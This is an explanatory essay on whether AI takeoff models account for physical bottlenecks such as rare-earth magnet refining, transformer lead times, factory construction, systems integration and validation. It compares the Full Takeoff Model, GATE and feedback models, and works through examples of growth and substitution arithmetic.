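# How AI takeoff models treat materials processing, integration and other intermediate steps

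## What lies between an AI capability and more physical output?

AI takeoff is the passage from AI systems that match people at some tasks to systems that far exceed them at nearly all tasks, together with the economic changes that follow. Researchers disagree about its speed. Some expect world output to double every year or so once machines can do all human work. Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best, much as earlier technologies did. Part of this disagreement concerns what happens after AI learns to do a job. People or machines must still dig the ore, refine it, ship it, build the factory and test the product. Each of these is a conversion step, a stage in turning a working capability or design into physical output in use.

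Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, distinguished two speeds in the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). Capability takeoff is the speed at which AI systems improve as they approach and pass human ability. Impact takeoff is the speed at which AI's effect on output and the physical world grows. Either can be faster. Regulation or scarce equipment could delay the impact of very capable systems for decades, or obstacles to adoption could shrink as the systems improve, so that the economic effects arrive faster than the capabilities did. In the growth model behind the report, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if machinery and technology stay fixed, because thinking cannot replace physical inputs such as the materials in a house. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Rose Hadshar therefore expect rapid physical growth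 to begin after the jump in AI capability and to be slower than that jump.

Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) defines explosive growth as a rise of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the combined output of all countries. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, uses the same threshold but measures it against the highest output of any earlier year, so that a rebound from a collapse does not count. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

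Growth rates are easier to compare as doubling times. A quantity growing at a continuous rate *g* doubles in 0.693/*g* years. The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At that pace, output doubles in between 22 and 23 years. Year-over-year growth of 30% equals a continuous rate of about 0.26, so output doubles in about 2.6 years. Output that doubles every year has a continuous rate of 0.693.

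Forecasts of yearly doubling usually assume full automation, meaning that machines can do every task in production, physical and cognitive, at a competitive cost. Cost matters because a robot that welds well at ten times a welder's wage will replace few welders. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because industrial arms have had the necessary strength and precision for half a century and lacked only a competent controller. Even if that is right, the robots still have to be built and installed in a working factory.

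### From ore to accepted production

Compact, powerful electric motors, such as those that bend a robot's elbow, often use neodymium-iron-boron magnets, which are about 30% rare earth elements by weight. In a 2022 investigation of magnet imports, the US Bureau of Industry and Security described the steps from mine to magnet.

Miners begin with an ore such as bastnaesite. Even at Mountain Pass in California, one of the richest deposits of its kind, the ore is only about 7% rare earths, so the mine must crush and concentrate it. Engineers tailor the concentration process to each deposit, so a method that works at one mine may need reworking at the next. Permits can add further delay.

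The concentrate contains chemically similar elements. Refiners dissolve it, usually take out the low-value cerium, and then separate the rest into individual oxides in a series of acid-filled tanks. This uses a lot of acid and water and leaves hazardous waste. Refiners tune each plant to its feedstock, so adapting one to ore from a new mine takes time and money.

The next step is making the metal. Most producers pass an electric current through a cell or use a chemical reduction with calcium, and both methods are energy-intensive and potentially dangerous. Leaching recovers 85 to 90% of the rare earths in bastnaesite, separation recovers 90 to 95% of what remains, and electrolytic refining of metals in general recovers 90 to 95%. If that last figure holds for rare earths, only about 69 to 81% of the rare earths that enter the leaching tanks come out as metal, so each extra tonne of metal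 requires more than a tonne of extra rare earths in concentrate.

To make a magnet, the manufacturer melts the metal with iron and boron, casts the alloy into thin strips, grinds these to powder, presses the powder in a magnetic field and bakes it in a furnace. The manufacturer then machines, coats and magnetises the result. Elbow motors run hot, so the alloy may also need dysprosium or terbium, two scarcer rare earths that help a magnet keep its strength at high temperatures. According to the International Energy Agency's briefing *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* (2026), the steps from oxide to metal and from metal to magnet are the tightest bottlenecks for countries trying to build a supply chain outside China. Few firms outside China sell the specialised equipment, and delivery can take several years.

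The motor maker winds copper wire around a steel core and fits magnets to the part that turns. A shortage of one small component can stop this work. In April 2025 China restricted exports of several rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Humanoid Robot Plan Hampered by China Rare Earth Curbs* (2025) reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the "magnet issue" had affected production of Optimus, the company's humanoid robot. The problem was in the motors. Adamas Intelligence's *Musk on rare earth export restrictions* (2025) quotes Musk as saying that the actuators in the arm use permanent magnets.

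An actuator combines a motor with gears, bearings, a position sensor and control electronics. The gears turn the motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A shortage of any part delays the whole unit, as does a gear that wears out too soon in testing. The robot maker then assembles the actuators with a frame, wiring, cameras and a power supply. These parts resemble those of a car, and in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), Binder expects robots to cost tens of thousands of dollars each at car-industry volumes. Reaching those volumes requires a factory, and Binder writes that most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

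A finished robot produces nothing until engineers install it in a work cell, the part of a factory laid out for one operation. They have to add grippers, safety barriers and power, and link the robot to the machines on either side. Making a machine function within a particular production line is called systems integration. Better AI should shorten the programming, which used to require engineers to specify every motion in advance, but it is less clear how much it would speed up the delivery of a custom gripper. The last step is validation, which means showing through tests that a product, material or process works and is safe enough to use. The cell makes trial parts, inspectors measure them, and the customer accepts or rejects the result. The robot's elbow motor adds to output only after acceptance, many months after its ore was mined.

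### Cost, waiting and irreplaceable inputs

An expensive conversion step may slow growth because it absorbs steel, energy and machine time that could have gone into making more machines. Buildings and other structures, for example, make up about 49% of the capital in the calculations of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*. Mining, by contrast, is only about 1% of US output, so Binder finds that even large increases in its cost do little to slow overall growth.

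Other steps cost little but take time that extra spending cannot shorten. In Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026), precast concrete needs two weeks to cure and some biological medicines need 30 to 60 days for cells to grow, and Binder leaves these periods unchanged even for an economy that AI runs around the clock. A richer builder can cure a hundred slabs at once, but the first slab is ready no sooner. How far this reasoning extends is disputed. In the discussion under Part 1, Binder argued that a growing economy can compensate for long lead times in chip production by expanding the sector's output. A commenter doubted that extra spending could make up for the delays in scaling up so complex an industry. They can both be right, because starting more projects at the same time makes the eventual increase larger but doesn't make it happen sooner.

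A step may also depend on an input that nothing else can replace in time. The IEA gives the example of ultra-high-purity gallium, which is used in some semiconductors and whose refining relies on one or two specialised equipment suppliers.

A necessary input can make up a tiny share of a product's cost and still determine when full production begins. Suppose a robot costs $30,000 to build, including $150 (an invented figure) for magnets, or 0.5% of the total. From month three, a company has the steel, electronics and assembly lines to make 1,000 robots a month, but it can buy only enough magnets for 100, so it makes 100. Spending another $10 million on assembly would not increase output. If a new magnet plant needs 24 months to obtain its equipment and start up, full production begins in month 24. A tenfold rise in the price of magnets would add only 4.5% to the cost of a robot, so an analyst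 who looked only at costs would miss the 21-month delay. Economists would call magnet making in this example a weak link, meaning a necessary task that improves slowly and limits the gains from faster tasks around it.

In practice, the company could outbid headphone makers for magnets or redesign the motor. Outbidding helps one firm much more than it helps an economy in which every firm wants more magnets. The IEA estimates that a stockpile covering a year of exposed rare earth imports for all countries outside China would cost about $200 million net to run, while fully applying the export controls China announced in 2025 would put $6.5 trillion of yearly production at risk. The larger figure is the value of goods exposed to a shortage, some of which would still get made.

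### Build time and lead time

Delays that look alike in a news report can have very different causes. Build time is how long the physical work takes, while lead time runs from order to delivery and includes waiting in a queue.

Power transformers, the machines that change the voltage of electricity on the grid, can take much longer to get than to make. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* puts the time to make one at about three months, but a 2025 survey by the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie, reported in Power Magazine, found an average lead time of 128 weeks. As recently as 2020 the wait was only months, according to NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft by a council that advises the US president on infrastructure. The wait grew because orders rose faster than factories could fill them.

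A plant that finishes ten transformers a month and has a backlog of 250 will deliver a new order in about 25 months, of which three are build time. Doubling the plant would halve the wait. Investment can therefore shorten a queue in a way that it can't shorten the time concrete takes to harden, although the extra plant has to pass through conversion steps of its own. Gas turbines are in a similar position. Bobby Noble, who manages turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute, wrote in 2026 that large units take more than five years from order to delivery, and that the limit appears to be manufacturing capacity rather than turbine technology. More output would need more castings, factory space, assembly lines and skilled workers.

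Binder excludes such backlogs when calculating how fast an automated economy could grow, on the grounds that they reflect the length of the queue. That is reasonable for an economy that has already built enough factories to match its growth, but in the first few years after a sudden rise in demand, the queue also limits growth.

### Input-output tables and substitution

Much of the quantitative argument rests on input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from every other industry to make its product. Statisticians compile them from surveys of businesses. An entry might give the dollars of electricity that aluminium smelters buy for each dollar of metal they sell. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 used it to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points, as Binder recounts. With added data on the buildings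 and machines each industry uses, researchers can estimate how fast a whole set of industries could copy itself.

Input-output tables include refining, transport and machinery, so they already count many conversion steps as purchases. They don't record how long those steps take, so researchers have to add delays separately. The 2017 US table also groups millions of products into about 400 industries. Rare earth magnets are grouped with many other goods, so a magnet shortage can be hidden in the industry average. Binder has acknowledged a related problem with chips, which may be hidden inside a larger sector in a coarser table used to model the transition from today's economy.

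In an input-output table, each industry's mix of inputs is normally fixed, but real producers can change theirs. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily they can do so. If motor makers cut their ratio of copper to aluminium by 5% when copper becomes 10% more expensive relative to aluminium, the elasticity is about 0.5. At zero, the mix cannot change, as with one steering wheel per car. At one, producers substitute just enough to keep each input's share of spending constant. Below one, an input that becomes scarcer takes a growing share of spending and limits output, however plentiful the other inputs become.

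Some materials in the elbow motor are easier to replace than others. Aluminium can replace copper in the windings if the designer accepts a motor about 1.3 times larger. The rare earths in the magnet are harder to replace, but demand for them can be reduced. After China restricted exports in 2010, Japanese policy and industry together brought the country's rare earth demand 30% below its 2010 level, according to the IEA. This took time. Substitution that is nearly impossible this quarter may be routine in five years, so a forecast of yearly doubling needs to make clear which of the two it assumes.

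Takeoff models can leave out a conversion step, assume it is quick, or count it. Davidson's measures of economic impact leave out various delays, and the *Takeoff speeds report* treats AI as able to do a task only if organisations could make the necessary changes to their work within a year. Binder counts construction and transport but assumes that integrating AI into the economy would take a few years at most, which would postpone an industrial boom without slowing it once it began. A sceptic can accept much of Binder's arithmetic and still ask whether steps hidden by the averages in the tables would hold down the growth rate for much longer. The forecast would change only if they did, or if the delay before the boom were long enough to matter in itself.

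## Which of these steps do takeoff models include?

Researchers usually build takeoff models around computing power and then connect them to the wider economy. A conversion step can come between AI's ability to do a job and its use in a real workplace, or between money invested and the finished machine or building. If a model has no delay or limit at either point, the speed of mines, building sites and test benches cannot affect its forecast.

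### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model for the *Takeoff speeds report*. Its main output is the time between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* traces the model's structure to Ajeya Cotra's method for predicting when AI will reach a given ability and to economists' earlier models of automation. The numbers are now out of date, since the largest training run when Davidson wrote used only about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, but the structure is still useful because Davidson spelled out each link between AI and the economy.

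In Davidson's model, AI progress depends on effective compute, which is the dollars spent on a training run multiplied by the calculations each dollar buys and by the efficiency of the algorithms. According to Open Philanthropy's summary of the model, Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. In the median simulation, that increase took three years.

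In the model, AI takes over a task once a company has completed a training run large enough for AI to learn it and the world has enough chips to replace everyone who does it. Output then rises, and part of the extra output buys more chips. These allow larger training runs and let more copies of AI work at once, so AI takes over more tasks and output rises again. AI also speeds up research on algorithms and chip design, which speeds up automation further. In one mid-range scenario, going from 20% to 100% of tasks took 5 years when AI contributed to its own progress and 14 years when it did not.

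The simple version of the equation for world output is:

Y = K^0.5 × L^(0.5(1 − f)) × C^(0.5f)

Here Y is output, K is physical capital, L is human labour, C is effective compute and f is the fraction of cognitive tasks that AI does. If effective compute grows at a continuous rate of 1.0 a year, Davidson's ballpark figure, it adds 0.5f to the growth rate of output. When AI does 60% of cognitive tasks, this adds 0.3, which is enough for explosive growth. When AI does all of them, it adds 0.5, which alone doubles output in about 1.4 years. Davidson's full version makes inputs harder to substitute for one another, so AI has to take over more tasks before growth becomes explosive.

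The capital stock, K, includes every refinery, lorry, crane and factory in the world. Investment adds to K immediately, so refining, transport and construction take no time, and a shortage of magnets cannot delay a motor while the steel for it sits unused.

Davidson gives integration slightly more attention, through the rule that firms must be able to adapt a task to AI within a year. But this rule only determines which tasks qualify. In the model, AI starts doing a task as soon as AI meets the rule for it. Davidson concedes in a footnote that regulation, resistance from established firms or the effort of fitting AI into a workflow could keep people doing a task for longer.

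The resulting error is larger when the economy grows faster. Suppose firms need ten months to rearrange each job and a model leaves out this delay. Its forecast of output for any given date would be about 2.5% too high in an economy growing by 3% a year, and about 78% too high in an economy that doubles every year. The forecast growth rate would be right in both cases, as long as the delay stayed the same and did not hold back the investment that drives growth.

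Davidson also accepts that automating one task can make the next easier to automate by standardising the surrounding work. The model leaves this effect out and makes the automation of each task depend only on the size of the largest training run. Davidson thought including the effect would make both very fast and very slow takeoffs less likely.

#### Physical limits without physical labour

The model does contain one strong physical limit. If capital and technology stay fixed, unlimited thinking can raise output at most about fourfold. This ceiling follows from giving capital half the weight in production and setting the elasticity of substitution at two-thirds. Davidson contrasts computers with other equipment. A company can move chips from training AI to running it without making new ones, so an economy with enough chips to train a very capable system can run many copies at once. Other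 capital grows much more slowly, and much of it has a single use. If robots replace workers but lorries do not, the economy needs many more of both.

After output reaches the ceiling, the model's economy grows more slowly than its reputation for fast takeoff suggests. Cognitive work becomes so plentiful that its share of income falls, the extra investment it paid for stops rising, and physical capital grows at a roughly constant rate. Growth then picks up only as general technology improves, and Davidson fixed the pace of that improvement in advance instead of letting AI affect it. As a result, physical capital takes many decades to reach yearly doubling. Davidson called this unrealistically long and expected billions of human-level AIs to design self-copying robot factories much sooner. The model therefore makes the early economic effects too quick because it omits deployment delays and,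 in Davidson's view, the later ones too slow because it omits robot factories.

The model also has no physical labour. Each task belongs either to equipment or to the brain, and disembodied AI can eventually do all of the brain's tasks. Davidson argues that much manual work is really cognitive, since a plumber's skill lies mostly in working out what is wrong and how to fix it. That is a fair point about wages, but it doesn't help much in predicting when machines will be available to do the physical part of the work. Installing a robot's safety barriers and power supply involves a good deal of physical work.

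#### Chips as the exception

The model treats chips in more detail because its AI progress depends on them. Better algorithms can run immediately on all existing computers, but a better chip has to be manufactured first, which may require new equipment. Davidson therefore tracks the world's stock of chips and adds each year's production to it, with an optional lag between designing a chip and starting to make it.

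Better chip designs raise total computing power gradually, because they apply only to newly made chips. Suppose a year's production would normally add a third to the stock, and engineers then double the speed of new chips. After a year, total computing power is 1.67 times its old level instead of 1.33 times, 25% more than without the faster chips. Davidson's estimates of the returns to hardware research are high enough for chip designs to improve faster and faster, but production would initially limit the effect on total computing power.

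Davidson's model also limits how fast production can expand. When Davidson wrote, no one could have spent $100 billion on AI chips, because Nvidia, which made a large share of them, had about $10 billion in yearly data-centre revenue. In the model, world chip production grows by about 22% a year once investment in AI takes off. If automation raises world growth from 3% to 5%, growth in chip production also rises by two points, to 24%. Davidson considered this cautious, because companies would probably direct AI's help towards chip plants first.

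So the model includes something like a build time for one industry, but not the steps behind it. Davidson expected no large delays from regulation or workplace changes in AI research and chip making. The model also leaves out ultra-pure gallium, suppliers of specialised refining equipment and electrical transformers, any of which could hold up a new plant or data centre.

#### Reading the forecasts

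Davidson applied a test proposed by AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, which counts takeoff as slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. In the simulations, slow takeoff had a 74% chance if training fully capable AI needed about 10³⁶ calculations with 2020 algorithms, and a 49% chance if it needed about 10³¹.

Those odds are based on output figures that leave out deployment delays, and including the delays could raise or lower them. A delay of fixed length would push both doublings back by about the same amount and barely change the odds. A delay that shrank as AI improved would bring the doublings closer together and make a fast takeoff more likely, while slow construction would move them further apart and make it less likely. Davidson reports the output figures but trusts the capability forecasts more, because turning capability into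 economic impact requires further assumptions about equipment, regulation and integration.

### GATE and the price of building quickly

*GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025), from the research group Epoch AI, takes a more economic approach. One module converts investment in chips and research into effective compute, and a second converts effective compute into automated tasks. A third calculates how automation affects output, consumption and saving, and puts part of the output back into AI investment. The model assumes a planner who chooses how much to invest to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

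*GATE* represents construction through adjustment costs on both computing equipment and other capital. The faster the planner tries to add capital, the more expensive it becomes, so fast expansion uses up resources that could have gone elsewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that a country usually builds five chip plants a year at $20 billion each. If it wants ten in one year, builders compete for the same crews and equipment, and each plant might cost $30 billion. These adjustment costs are an advance on the Full Takeoff Model, which limits expansion only in chip production.

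An adjustment cost lets the planner build faster by spending more. This is reasonable when the delay comes from a queue, but not when a process has a minimum duration. The planner can have all ten plants this year by paying $30 billion for each, but a real builder may need two years to build the first one however much it spends.

The planner also has perfect foresight in the baseline version of *GATE*. A planner who knows exactly when AI will be able to run a factory can start building the factory two years earlier, so even a realistic build time would cause little delay. Companies have to guess, and one that builds too early may go bankrupt. Users can switch on an option in which investors are uncertain about how much computing power automation requires and learn as they go, which would tend to reduce early investment. Another option has the planner undervalue research's benefits to the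 rest of society, so that research receives too little money.

Users can also add an input with a fixed supply, such as land or natural resources. This input could represent a permanently scarce ore. Refined dysprosium is harder to represent because its supply may be nearly fixed for three years and then expand as new plants open.

*GATE* leaves integration out of its treatment of labour. It does not distinguish manual from cognitive tasks, so additional computing power makes warehouse lifting automatable by the same rule as translation, whether or not anyone has built the robots. Workers who lose a task either move smoothly to the remaining tasks or leave the labour force permanently, depending on which case the user selects. Neither case includes time for workers to retrain, such as an accountant learning to install machinery.

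Some omissions may lead models to underestimate growth in an automated economy. Epoch AI left productivity improvements unrelated to AI development out of *GATE*, partly to keep the calculation manageable. If an AI chemist found a solvent that halved the time needed to separate rare earths, the economy in the model would gain nothing from it.

### Research that speeds up other research

A later model by Davidson and the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek does include these gains. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) models the economy as a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better software might help engineers design better chips, which might in turn make AI researchers more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. In the model, growth accelerates without limit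 if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the tendency of new ideas to become harder to find.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with a single sector, as in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), where A is the efficiency of AI software and the stock of chips is fixed. Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. Because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, research output rises by a factor of only 2^λ, where λ is at most one. Each further proportional gain in A also becomes harder by a factor of 2^β. The growth rate of A is therefore proportional to A^(λ − β), and growth speeds up whenever λ is greater than β.

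If, for illustration, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 15%, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about ten and a half months, the third takes about nine, and an unlimited number fit into less than eight years. Mathematicians call that end point a singularity. If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before.

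Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to reach infinity, and Ord treats a singularity in a model as a sign that something outside the equation must take over before that date. This is a useful way to read the main result of Davidson and colleagues, whose simulation reaches a singularity within six years given full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors. Office work might account for much of that 5%, so the result does not obviously depend on robots or automated mines.

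The abstract adds that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if task automation advances fast enough. Sceptics about conversion steps have most reason to question that condition. Operating a kiln is a task that a sufficiently capable machine can take over. But suppose a customer requires a new gearbox to run for 1,000 hours before accepting it. Those six weeks of running time are not a task, so automating the technician who watches the gearbox does not shorten them. Testing many gearboxes at once gives better statistics but still takes six weeks. An accelerated test might take less time, if the customer trusts it. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the plain-language account by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues of their own work, also makes the large boost to goods and services conditional on people deploying abundant intelligence throughout the economy.

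### How long one trip around the loop takes

Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, found a more general problem with models of this type. Their equations let every small improvement feed back into further improvement immediately. In practice, researchers have to design, train and test a new AI system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time for one full cycle the generation time.

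If every generation takes six months, ten generations take five years, and a finite number of improvements gives a finite result, however large each one is, so a singularity is impossible. If each generation instead takes half as long as the one before (twelve months, then six, then three), an unlimited number of generations fits within 24 months, and even a fixed gain per generation would produce a singularity.

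A conversion step sets a minimum generation time. If a loop contains a process that takes at least a month, the series above goes 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 1, 1, 1, and the months add up without limit. Ord expects faster-than-exponential progress to end at about the point where the generation time cannot fall any further. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar result in a different way. Once AI systems can do a great deal of research very quickly, the length of the development cycle becomes one of the limits on how fast improvements can build on each other.

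This does not by itself rule out explosive growth. Ord also describes growth that outpaces every exponential without ever reaching a singularity, and explosive growth, at 30% a year, requires neither a singularity nor faster-than-exponential growth. A loop that doubles productive capacity every two years gives growth of 41% a year, even if the doubling time never shortens. With three-year doublings, growth is 26% a year, just below the threshold. A fixed delay could therefore decide whether growth is explosive, but only if it is inside the loop and lasts for years.

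How many conversion steps a loop contains depends on what AI is improving. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* distinguishes three loops, through software, chip technology and chip production. It gives rough odds that each could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These odds don't cover how long each cycle would take. The chip production loop contains the most mining, construction and equipment delivery, while the software loop contains almost none. A takeoff could therefore begin quickly in software, run into diminishing returns there, and continue at the pace of chip production.

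Ord groups the takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, with these feedback models. The standard equation in this family tracks AI capability and has no term for factories or robots. Modelers can use it to estimate when AIs might become superhuman researchers. They need a separate estimate for how soon robots would then fill the factories, and the reasons for believing the equation don't support that estimate.

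### The models compared

The table sorts each conversion step by how the modellers handled it. "Omitted" means the step has no limit or duration of its own, even if its buildings and machines are part of total capital. "Assumed quick" means the modellers recognise the change but let it happen without delay. The entries for Davidson and colleagues cover the condition for explosive growth and the six-year simulation.

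| Model | Refining | Transport | Construction | Integration | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Omitted | Omitted | Assumed quick, except for a limit on chip production | Assumed quick | Omitted, apart from an optional lag for new chips |
| *GATE* | Omitted, though users can add a fixed natural resource | Omitted | Priced as a friction | Assumed quick | Omitted |
| Davidson and colleagues | Omitted | Omitted | Assumed quick | Assumed quick | Omitted |

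None of the three represents every step separately. Binder's input-output estimates come closer, but they belong to a different kind of model, which starts from an automated economy and calculates how fast it could grow. No model here covers the whole process from a new AI capability, through ore processing and construction, to a tested product.

### Forecasting capability alone

The modellers can reasonably defend these omissions because they set out to forecast capability. Davidson argues in the *Takeoff speeds report* that economic signs may appear only long after AI has become dangerous. Scarce equipment might slow the spread of new technology but still leave whoever controls advanced AI with a large military advantage. Regulation might keep AI out of hospitals while software research goes ahead. Someone who wants to know how much time remains for safety research has good reason to prefer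 a capability forecast, and leaving out cement and magnets does that forecast little harm.

Leaving these steps out is easiest to defend for progress that needs no new hardware, since no mine or factory has to expand. Davidson examined whether AI systems could keep improving their own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. This requires each doubling of total research effort to more than double the software's efficiency. Data on image recognition suggested almost three doublings of efficiency for every doubling of effort. Davidson lowered this estimate to about one, because research effort had probably grown faster than the data showed, some of the gains looked like one-offs, and returns should fall as software approaches its limits. That gave about even odds that progress would accelerate. Allowing for new capabilities as well as greater efficiency raised the odds to about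 85%, and allowing for a shortage of chips lowered them to about 65%. Davidson's median guess was that this acceleration would make AI's cognitive output about 300 times larger before it slowed.

The slides *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) open with a quoted claim that automated AI engineers would themselves solve whatever bottlenecks remained, even if robotics lagged and society was slow to adopt AI.

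That is plausible where the bottleneck is a lack of good ideas, such as better controllers for robot arms or motor designs that need less dysprosium. It is much less convincing where the obstacle is the time a step takes. A thousand excellent engineers can redesign a separation plant, but they still have to order its equipment, build it and tune it to the ore.

The defence also fails when capability depends on conversion steps. Davidson's loop from output to chips to larger training runs depends on chip plants and data centres, and new data centres have to wait for electrical transformers. A transformer shortage would slow capability takeoff as well as impact takeoff. AI companies can outbid other buyers for a while, but this works less well as they grow, and they grow very fast in a forecast where computing power keeps multiplying.

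The defence does not cover someone who uses a capability model's date to predict an industrial boom. Suppose a model puts full automation of cognitive work in 2030, and a commentator concludes that world output will double in 2031. The model supports only the 2030 date. To support the 2031 claim, the commentator has to show that robots, factories and materials could double within the year.

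## Can one slow step hold back a whole economy?

Suppose robots, factories and most materials could double within a year, but one necessary step could not. The rise in output would then depend on how easily producers could substitute other inputs for that step. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti argue that they can substitute very little, so the tasks that improve slowly restrain the whole economy for decades. Critics mostly accept their formula but dispute the numbers that go into it.

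### The formula and a worked example

Economists often describe production as a set of tasks that combine with a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (α₁X₁^ρ + α₂X₂^ρ + … + αₙXₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is total output, Xᵢ is the amount of task i done, and αᵢ is the task's weight, with the weights adding up to one. The substitution parameter ρ, which users of *GATE* can change, sets the elasticity of substitution to 1/(1 − ρ). At ρ = −1 the elasticity is 0.5, and a more negative ρ makes tasks harder to substitute for one another.

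When ρ is negative, X₁^ρ shrinks towards zero as X₁ grows, so an unlimited task drops out of the sum. Output then depends only on the tasks that are still scarce.

In an economy with 100 equally weighted tasks and one unit of each, output Y is also one. If machines make 95 of the tasks unlimited and the other five stay at one unit, the 95 terms vanish and Y = 0.05^(1/ρ). Output then rises to about 4.5 when ρ is −2, 20 when it is −1, and about 100 when it is −0.65. Davidson's fourfold ceiling on what unlimited thinking can add comes from the same arithmetic.

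Output can still grow very quickly on the way to its ceiling. Suppose the 95 tasks double every year while the other five stay fixed. At ρ = −2, output grows by 86% in the first year, 62% in the second, 30% in the third and 10% in the fourth. At ρ = −1, growth stays above 30% for five years. In this example, growth is explosive at first, but the five fixed tasks end it within a few years.

### When the freed workers move

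The example leaves everyone who used to do the 95 automated tasks idle. If workers were spread evenly over the 100 tasks at the start, dividing the displaced workers equally among the remaining five would give each of those tasks 20 times as many workers. The ceiling would then rise 20-fold, provided the new workers do these tasks as well as the people already there.

| Substitution parameter ρ | Elasticity | Ceiling on output if freed workers stay idle | Ceiling if they move |
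|---|---|---|---|
| Minus infinity | 0 | 1× | 20× |
| −2.33 (Jones and Tonetti's main case) | 0.3 | 3.6× | 72× |
| −2 | 0.33 | 4.5× | 89× |
| −1 | 0.5 | 20× | 400× |
| −0.65 | 0.61 | 100× | 2,000× |

Binder's reply to the sceptics corresponds to the top row. Binder points out that output can still grow 20-fold with one task in 20 left to humans, even if no task can stand in for any other. A 20-fold rise would take more than four years if output doubled every year, and more than eleven years at 30% annual growth. An economy could therefore meet the definition of explosive growth for a decade while people still did one task in 20.

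Some of Jones and Tonetti's best-known figures don't account for displaced workers moving to other tasks. Software is about 2% of US output, so making it unlimited would raise output by about 2% if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and by less than 1% if it is 0.3. Making all cognitive work unlimited, which they put at a third of output, would add only 18% at 0.3. If the displaced office workers doubled the labour on the remaining human tasks, the same formula would give about 48%. That gain is still modest because the stock of machines, which accounts for the remaining third of income, has not increased. Their long-run simulations do let workers move and machines accumulate.

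The right-hand column of the table depends on people being able to do the remaining work. An accountant may need years to become a competent electrician, and extra workers won't increase the supply of dysprosium unless there are mines and separation plants for them to work in.

### Why a small cost share can mislead

Analysts often judge a step's importance by its share of total cost, which is a good rule for small changes. Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that, in an efficient economy, a small productivity gain in one industry raises total output in proportion to that industry's sales. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi extended the result to large changes in 2019 and found that an input's cost share understates the damage from losing it when nothing else can replace it.

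In the example of the robot maker with a magnet shortage, magnets were 0.5% of the cost of each robot. If the supply of magnets fell by 90%, the cost-share rule would predict a loss of about 0.45% of output, while the formula gives a loss of 18% at an elasticity of one-third, 63% at 0.2, and 90% at zero. Ten times as many magnets would raise output by only about 0.25% at an elasticity of one-third.

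Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the gains from AI, because nearly all of them have to improve, but that someone who wants to do harm has to break only one, for example by hacking the financial system.

### How much past growth came from automation?

Jones and Tonetti estimate how strongly weak links have held back growth in the past. They work with total factor productivity, the part of growth that additional labour and machinery do not explain. In US private business it rose by an average of 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. They split this into two parts:

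productivity growth = baseline + (capital's share of income) × (how much faster machines improve than people)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks, plus every other source of improvement. Jones and Tonetti put it at −0.1% a year at most. Capital's share averaged 0.35, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performed. Multiplying capital's share by that gap and adding the baseline gives roughly the 1.2% in the data.

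They then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. At least 87% of the productivity growth would have disappeared. Improving machines on a fixed set of tasks soon stops helping, because the tasks that people still do hold output back. On this account, most growth came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly.

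The weakest part of the evidence is the measure of automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate what fraction of each task machines did in each period. By this count, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. When they halve the resulting automation rate, the machines' minimum lead over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the accounting no longer shows that automation drove growth. The estimates have also changed between versions. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), which summarises a talk the two gave in February, automation accounted for around half of past growth.

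The elasticity of 0.3 has better support. Studies of how easily firms swap labour for capital mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and the elasticity between tasks should be lower, since those studies also capture firms automating more tasks when wages rise. Spending on computers also suggests a low elasticity. Chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computing equipment fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing had been a good substitute for other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share on it as it became cheaper.

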